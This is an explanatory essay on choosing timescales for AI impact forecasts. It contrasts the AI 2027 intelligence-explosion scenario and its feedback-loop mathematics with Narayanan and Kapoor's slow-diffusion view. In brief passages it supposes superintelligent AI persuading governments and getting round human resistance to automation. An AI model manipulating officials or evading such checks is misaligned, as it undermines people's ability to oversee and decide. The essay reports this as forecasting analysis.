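# Choosing the timescale for forecasts of AI's impact

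## What a forecast's timescale is

Forecasts of the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how economies and daily life will change as a result. AI companies, government statisticians, economists and independent forecasters publish these forecasts, and they disagree widely. They disagree partly about the technology itself and partly because of their choice of timescale, which they often leave unstated. An event forecast predicts a turning point that can be dated, after which conditions differ sharply. A structural forecast describes slow change in institutions, production and habits, with no single decisive date.

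In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made an event forecast about office work. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, and that within 12 to 18 months it would fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer (reported in Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, and by The Decoder). That puts the change between February and August 2027.

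The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gave a structural answer six months later. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative support occupations losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0%, as employers build automation tools, some of them AI, into their routines. This is the largest loss of any major occupational group, but it comes to only about 75,000 jobs a year out of roughly 19 million. Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau, told the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that productivity-enhancing technologies had been limiting demand for office staff through the last several rounds of projections. On that view, AI is the latest of several technologies, including the word processor, to limit that demand.

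The two answers don't directly contradict each other, because Suleyman was talking about tasks and the Bureau counts jobs. The lawyers and accountants he mentioned also fall outside the Bureau's office group, which covers people such as accounting clerks and postal workers. And the Bureau says its projections describe what would follow from stated assumptions and are not forecasts. Even so, a school-leaver thinking of training as a bookkeeper would get very different impressions from the two answers.

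### Four quantities

Suleyman's prediction leaves no time between AI being able to do a task and employers using it for that task. These are separate events, and a full forecast includes four quantities: the date a capability arrives, the speed of progress after that, the delay between the capability and its widespread use, and the period over which people judge the result.

People in the field call an estimate of when AI will reach a milestone a timeline. *AI Timelines*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, uses the term for any milestone, from human-level AI to the simulation of a mouse. A date therefore means little without its milestone, and small changes in how the milestone is worded can move the date a long way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the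 research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. AI systems already write code and help design experiments for their successors. Sarma and colleagues worry about a much higher threshold, the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development.

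"Slow takeoff" usually means a smooth takeoff, without a sudden jump, but many people take it to mean a late one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because at every stage the existing AI is already helping to produce more AI.

Discussing the delay between capability and use requires distinguishing deployment, adoption and diffusion. Deployment means making a capability available to users, as when a company releases a system that can review contracts. Adoption occurs when a law firm decides to use the system. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, including the changes it brings to organisations, laws and norms. Over the following years, the firm may hire fewer trainees, its insurer may rewrite the liability policy, and a court may have to rule on who is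 responsible for a missed clause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished adoption from diffusion in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and stressed that adoption concerns the use of software, not its availability. A product can become available overnight to everyone with an internet connection without changing their working habits.

Counting adopters also doesn't show how much each one uses the technology. A lawyer who consults a chatbot once a month and one who drafts with it all day both count as adopters, but they differ in intensity of use, which might be measured as a share of working hours. Economists who compare countries often use a narrower measure, the adoption lag, which is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given place. It leaves out how far use then spreads. These distinctions matter most for general-purpose technologies,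 which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did.

A forecast's timescale also includes the period over which it is judged. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics first considered self-driving vehicles, its economists decided that regulation and safety worries would hold back any effect on jobs in the short to medium term. The number of drivers of heavy trucks in the United States then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023, and the Bureau considers its caution vindicated so far. That is a fair judgement for 2023, but it doesn't settle what will happen by 2035. Early figures on office work are equally unhelpful as a test. The Jamaica Gleaner reports that unemployment among US office and administrative support workers rose from 3.6% in June 2025 to 4.0% in June 2026, which is consistent with either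 forecast.

Set against the four quantities, the two answers about office work look like this:

| Quantity | Suleyman | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date the capability arrives | By about mid-2027 | None given |
| Speed of further progress | Fast, driven by growth in computing power | In line with the historical record |
| Delay before widespread use | Close to none | Long enough for gradual change |
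| When to judge the result | 2027 | 2035 |

The Bureau's column depends heavily on its second row. The Bureau projects past relationships forward, and it says this method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has historically. It keeps to the historical pattern because it has no data to estimate how the effects of a faster advance would differ between industries.

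### Agreeing on one, parting on another

Forecasters can agree on when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about how quickly it will change the world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra supposes that in 2028 someone builds AI able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, measured at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On a fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On a slow-takeoff view, that feedback has to wait until machines also automate the physical side, including chips and factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics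 expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that many people who feel relaxed about AI's dangers expect powerful AI very soon but think it will take a very long time to change the world.

Forecasters can also agree about when AI will be capable of something but disagree about how long its effects will take to follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. A single forecaster may also make both kinds of prediction. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of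 the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that it would take about ten years to go from actually using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. He attributed the difference to deployment lags, resistance from workers and firms, and caution. He was not confident in it, partly because superhuman AI might be good at getting round such barriers, and his ten-year estimate applied only if the AI did what people wanted.

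*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others for their economic forecasts, then asked again under the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Holding AI progress fixed separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, published under the same title, puts the average probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61% among economists and 62% among AI experts. Yet when economists assumed rapid progress, the range they thought 80% likely to contain annual economic growth in 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. Across the experts, beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the long-run disagreement than beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This is evidence about opinions, and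 the experts may all be wrong, but it suggests that better timelines alone would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### The S-shaped curve

Most accounts of diffusion use the same picture: slow growth at first, then a steep middle, then a levelling off. The usual formula is the logistic function,

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where s(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology in year t, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, t₀ is the year in which it reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. The S comes from a simple assumption. In any year the number of new users depends both on how many people already use the technology (others copy them) and on how many are left to win over. Early on there are few to copy, and late on few left to win.

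Suppose use has a ceiling of 100% and rises from 10% to 90% in T years. The ratio of users to non-users then grows from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. On a logistic curve with growth rate k, that ratio multiplies by e^k every year, so k = ln 81 / T, or about 4.39 / T. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where its slope is k/4.

If the rise takes 20 years, k is about 0.22 and the steepest year adds about 5.5 percentage points. If it takes 4 years, k is about 1.10 and the steepest year adds about 27 percentage points. Both curves pass through 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The slow curve takes five years to get from each of these levels to the next, and the fast curve takes one year.

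The slow curve looks almost straight on a chart that covers only its middle ten years, when use climbs from 25% to 75% by 4.3 to 5.5 points a year. Most people would call it a trend. On a chart of five centuries, 25 centimetres wide, the whole rise from 10% to 90% takes up one centimetre, with a flat line near zero before it and a flat line near 100% after it. It looks like a step, and a historian working at that scale could reasonably describe it as an event. The fast curve can look gradual if it is plotted month by month, because it never gains more than about 2.3 points in a month.

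So whether a change looks "gradual" or "sudden" depends partly on the width of the chart. The speed in years still matters, because people live and plan in years. Over a three-year training course centred on the halfway point, use rises by about 16 percentage points on the slow curve and about 68 on the fast one. A student who began the course in the fast case would face that larger rise however the chart was drawn.

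Neither curve contains a discontinuity, which is a jump far above the earlier trend. Growth can be fast without such a jump, so forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff need not expect a discontinuity. Davidson assumed continuous progress and still gave a probability of about 15% to a takeoff lasting less than a year and about 60% to one lasting less than five years.

The logistic curve describes adoption, but a technology need not follow it, and the curve is a poor guide early on, when people most want one. While few people use a technology, its growth is close to exponential whatever its ceiling. At 5% use, a technology heading for a ceiling of 30% grows only about an eighth more slowly than one with the same k heading for 90%, and survey error can easily hide a difference that small. AI's ceiling may also move, because the product keeps improving while people adopt it.

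### Three positions

The event view, which the scenario *AI 2027* popularized, is that AI will bring a sharp break once it can do AI research by itself. On the slow-diffusion view, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI as normal technology", the large effects will take decades because people and institutions change slowly. Historians who follow Fernand Braudel consider even longer periods, and think that structures lasting for centuries shape what any single invention can change.

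How much *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree depends on the timescale. In 2025, writers from both camps met at a workshop to find near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but they found none, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had similar expectations for the next few years but very different ones for the decades after that.

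## The case for forecasting AI as a sudden event

People who forecast a sudden break expect AI to take over the work of improving AI inside a handful of companies, and to become so capable in the process that earlier rates of adoption are no longer much of a guide. They don't generally base this forecast on law firms and hospitals taking up AI faster than they took up computers.

The core of the argument dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then be an "intelligence explosion", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

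Good's passage gives no rate or date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied a rate in 1985, in a model that Ord describes. In the model, computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then take over the work of making them faster. After one doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the computers in the model are infinitely fast. In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

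### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published within Vinge's window, describes the explosion month by month. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research. A "progress multiplier" measures how much AI speeds up the company's work on algorithms. A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier leaves out gains from more computing power, which accounted for about half of AI progress when the scenario was written. Better algorithms accounted for the other half.

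In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5. OpenBrain's AI solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at long tasks. By January 2027 a successor has raised the multiplier to 3. It is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better "research taste", meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running.

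In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain fully automates coding in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of a new model, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only 4 times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding was only one of the bottlenecks in research. But OpenBrain can now produce training exercises easily, and it uses them to teach the AI the skills it still lacks, including research taste. By June, progress is 10 times as fast as it would be without AI, and most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. They make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December.

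In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) arrived at those nine months by first estimating, for each stage, how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with no help from AI and no extra computing power for training. They then shortened each estimate according to the multiplier.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (median and 80% range) |
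| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

Nineteen years of human research, done at a speed that climbs from 25 to 250 times the human one, takes about four months.

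A range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years is little better than not knowing, even though the dates look precise. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition because they had too little evidence to extrapolate from. Even assuming that a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote much of the scenario's prose, called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave median dates for full automation of coding that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

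In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains why the scenario moves so fast. Sceptics usually expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI itself, and regulation and the time it takes to build factories to slow the automation of the economy. If both apply, AI spends decades getting a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and using the proceeds to get a little smarter again. *AI 2027* avoids this cycle because its AI improves mainly through better software, which needs no new factories. The result is a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise hardly changed, and the automation of the wider economy begins in earnest only after that.

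### The feedback loop in numbers

Everything then depends on whether better software can keep producing better software. Most recent attempts to answer this use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI as follows. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

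dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ is the return to research effort. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, the labour force grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kS for some constant k. Substituting this and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

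(1/S) · dS/dt = c · S^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls.

This illustration uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 and assumes that the first doubling of S takes six months. That doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes the research effort 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as effective, but the next doubling is 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as hard. The second doubling therefore takes 1.32/1.52 = 0.87 times as long as the first, and the same ratio applies to each later doubling. The doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 months and so on, a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings would take 6/(1 − 0.8706), or about 46, months.

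With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 months and so on, and their sum never converges.

| Improvement in software | Time with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Time with λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 40 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 10 years |
| About 33,000-fold (15 doublings) | 41 months | 24 years |
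| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 43 months | 50 years |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, software has improved about 4.5-fold in the accelerating case and 3.7-fold in the other, a gap that any real measure of software quality could easily miss. After 43 months, the figures are roughly a million-fold and 40-fold.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity at month 46 literally. A model that predicts one must stop matching reality before then. He also objects that in the equation each improvement feeds back into research at once, whereas in practice a person or an AI has to design a new system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and software quality stays finite however large each jump is. Growth could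 still be faster than exponential. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, doublings take less than three months from about month 23 onwards, so each generation would have to deliver more than one doubling to keep up. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their own model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

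### What the calculation assumes

The ratio r = λ/β determines whether real AI research resembles the first column or the second. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, from three branches of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

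A λ of 1.40 is odd, though. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, but in Ord's account of the model λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still an explosion, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) published these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they also have little confidence in them. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each branch, which misses ideas borrowed from outside that branch. For two of the three branches, the 90% range extends well below 1.

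The equation also holds computing power fixed. This is cautious in one respect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that the supply of chips will probably keep growing, which makes an explosion more likely. But the historical data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some inventions, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are useful mainly at large scale. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from the added computing power, and Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

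Setting E = kS assumes that AI labour has fully replaced human labour. If people still have to do even one essential task, they limit the pace of the whole. The scenario's superhuman coders, whose multiplier is only 4, illustrate this. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days, and they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They estimate that, with full replacement, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. The AI's ability matters as well as the number of copies. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. By the same reasoning, a more intelligent AI might be worth more than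 any number of mediocre ones, in which case the equation understates the feedback.

The need to run experiments seems the most serious concern. Researchers test ideas by running them on chips, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power. Under a standard economic formula, extra labour on its own then counts for only a third as much, and all their estimates of r fall below 1. The same correction cuts λ in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.2. Since β is still 0.4, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the million-fold improvement takes 50 years instead of 43 months.

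In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour is a good substitute, so an intelligence explosion could happen. The other version accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as the models do, and there extra labour achieves very little without extra chips. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. They sometimes can, but nobody has shown to what extent.

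A less extreme assumption still conflicts with the scenario. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, to a year's progress every twelve days. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 50 by September 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 2,000 for superintelligence, so they must be assuming that clever researchers can economise on experiments better than this formula allows. They may be right, because the formula's limit is very sensitive to one parameter, and the research group Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of it.

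Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r = 0.7 in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. On a chart covering decades, this would look like a sudden event. The starting speed is a guess, and a shortage of chips for experiments could lower it, but a burst like this requires much weaker feedback than an explosion does.

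### The boldest adopters

A takeoff inside one company would matter less if everyone else took decades to use the result. Alexander and his co-authors address this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

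Alexander and his co-authors reply that this evidence covers only the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the product to its records and train its staff. A doctor needs nobody's approval to paste a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what she has missed. One early study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that Alexander, himself a doctor, finds believable. Because a chatbot can take instructions much as a junior colleague does, it fits into existing work without a special installation project.

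They also argue that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter more than average users. The laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and start using new models immediately. Officials who use AI to help write rules could later use it to remove rules that hinder AI. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, over a year before it starts buying AI on a significant scale in the scenario.

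The argument is much stronger for laboratories than for governments. The feedback loop needs only one adopter, and Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI was writing over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. The evidence on government is thin. Alexander and his co-authors rely on a suspicion that White House staff took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denied. An official can also consult a chatbot every day without giving it any authority.

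### From the data centre to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor considered the possibility of a fast takeoff inside AI laboratories, and they say their argument would still hold. They think AI's benefits and risks both come from putting it to use, so its effects would arrive slowly even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers had to make each round safe on public roads before attempting a larger one. Drug testing and economic policy face similar limits because they involve experiments on people.

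Alexander and his co-authors answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attribute the long delay in self-driving cars to the amount of data that AI needed, and say future AI may need far less. That is a reasonable answer about learning to drive, but even a perfect robot driver would need a legal right to be on the road, and someone would have to build the car. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion, concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

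Alexander cites a precedent from the Second World War. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and official support, as well as existing factories and staff to draw on. The scenario's forecasters expect superintelligent AI to have all of these advantages and to convert the economy in about one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical of that timeline.

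Willow Run shows that large institutions can move fast when they want to, but Ford was working for a government that badly wanted bombers. Rapid automation by superintelligent AI would need a government that wanted it just as badly, and the forecasters give two reasons to expect one. Rivalry with China would make delay look dangerous, and the AI itself would be extremely persuasive. Military rivalry has hurried governments many times before, but superhuman persuasion is a guess about a system that doesn't exist yet. If the guess is wrong, voters, courts and regulators keep their usual power to delay automation.

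Slow institutions don't delay everything equally, however. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Slow institutions would delay the vaccine more than the virus, so a forecaster who expects AI to take decades to affect economic growth can't assume that its dangers will take as long.

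## The case for forecasting AI as a technology that spreads over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the slow-diffusion view, expect AI to keep improving and compare its eventual importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. They disagree with the event forecasters about what happens once a capability exists. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. People had to build products around them, learn to use them, and change firms and laws to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the same way, with its large economic and social effects arriving over decades. They call this the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

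Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduced the essay to a claim about cause and effect. A long chain of steps separates a gain in AI capability from its effects on society, and many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design doesn't remove them.

### The four stages

The guide divides the chain into four stages: researchers develop methods, companies turn them into applications, individuals start using the applications, and organisations and laws then adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate each stage with software.

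| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and a shortage of new ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the need to learn from failures in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Agreement between many parties, and changes to organisations and laws |

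The argument depends least on the limits on how quickly AI methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect AI's effects to be slow if this obstacle disappeared.

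They concede that some of the work at the applications stage is shrinking. Each advance in AI methods has reduced the programming that a new task requires, and a language model now makes a translation app almost trivial to build. They see much smaller reductions where errors have serious consequences or where the AI is only one part of a product. For example, a social media feed runs on general machine-learning models, but its developers still write the surrounding business rules and interface by hand, which can take around a million lines of code. Some products also have to fail in the real world before their developers can improve them. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her conversation with Narayanan, that this delays developers both because they must wait for the data and because people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

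Unreliability also keeps capable systems out of use. In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan distinguished two ways an AI agent can be 70% accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can use it for those tasks. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, the company can hardly use it unsupervised. Standard tests give both agents the same score. His team measured reliability separately from accuracy in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

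How far those percentage points support a sceptic depends on the starting level of reliability. If reliability means the share of runs without a failure, going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds. Still, these results are better evidence about today's general-purpose agents than anything in the 2025 essay, which draws mostly on older and narrower systems.

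Narayanan and Kapoor separate early adoption from adaptation, though both involve people changing what they do, because individuals can change their own habits without anyone's agreement and organisations often can't. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved can see how much is lost by not modernising it. Factory owners who bought electric motors likewise gained little until they had redesigned their factories. Narayanan said in his keynote that this kind of adaptation to AI had not really started.

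### Courts, hospitals and cars

The essay's broadest evidence is a review of about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for making decisions about people by predicting their future. Most of these systems used old statistical methods, namely simple regressions on a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine-learning methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate how it will behave outside test conditions.

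Elsewhere in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many human outcomes depend so much on chance that no method can predict them much better than people already do. If reoffending is one of them, a court that keeps using regression isn't being slow, because the newer method has little to offer it. The review doesn't show whether this or slow adoption is the right explanation. It also describes which methods institutions were using, but not how long they take to switch when a clearly better one appears.

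Their example of what can go wrong is a tool that Epic, an American hospital software company, built to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. In the tests, the model was therefore partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, and in real use that information would come too late to help.

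This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful with the next tool. But it is also partly evidence against the claim that careful institutions slow AI down, because hospitals were already using this one before anyone established how badly it worked.

Self-driving cars fit the argument better, because the AI's slow learning accounts for only part of their two-decade delay. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) observes that people still resist self-driving cars although the cars are safer than human drivers. Rushing didn't help companies compete either. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, came out ahead. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety largely explains who succeeded. That is plausible, but a few companies in one industry, where a crash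 makes the news and its cause is usually clear, are weak evidence for a general rule. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because nobody could easily trace the harm to the product.

### Whether the evidence extends to chatbots and agents

Scott Alexander and his co-authors object that this evidence covers only the most cautious users. The guide responds with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Alexander cited a figure of 76% for the use of ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and much of the gap is probably due to how each survey defined its question.

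Narayanan and Kapoor approve of doctors asking AI for second opinions, because even an unreliable AI can catch a mistake. They expect malpractice liability and professional codes to stop doctors from handing over the decision to it. This distinction between advising and deciding narrows their claim considerably. The review of 50 uses covers systems whose output feeds directly into an official decision, so it is of little help in predicting how fast professionals will adopt AI as an adviser.

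Consumer chatbots have also reached people before developers found their faults. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, it apparently didn't expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved bizarrely in long ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that testing misses even obvious problems. It also shows that a company may release a product before solving its problems when a failure would do the company little harm. The speed limit at the applications stage seems to apply only where failure would seriously harm someone who can refuse the product.

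Software engineering is a harder test for the view that AI will spread over decades, because programmers took up coding agents very quickly and faced few legal obstacles. In his keynote, Narayanan divides a software project into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can integrate, maintain and take responsibility for. He thinks AI is shortening only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If a project needed 30 days, 10 of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 21 days. Even with instant coding it takes 20, so speeding up coding alone can never make the whole project more than one and a half times as fast.

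The sum is correct, but it assumes that AI doesn't shorten the other 20 days. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks this is the only fundamental disagreement left. theahura has heard no good reason why AI couldn't learn any particular human task, including managing other AIs, when a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. If that works for talking to customers and planning projects, AI would shorten those 20 days too.

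Whether another of the essay's arguments holds depends on the same dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when a machine makes a task cheap, the task will lose value and people will move to work that machines can't yet do, so there will be no single moment when most of the economy is automated. People can keep moving only while such work exists. Past automation always left plenty, but theahura argues that a system able to learn from recordings of any job might learn the new jobs about as quickly as people do.

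### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks

The obstacles to using AI lie outside the laboratory, but they wouldn't slow its spread much if capable AI could remove them. Intelligence helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others. AI can plausibly connect a new product to a company's old software, and document the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor think each organisation will have to teach its AI separately. Both tasks require a lot of skilled office work, which more capable AI supplies. Privacy rules and companies' reluctance to share data would slow this work but not prevent it.

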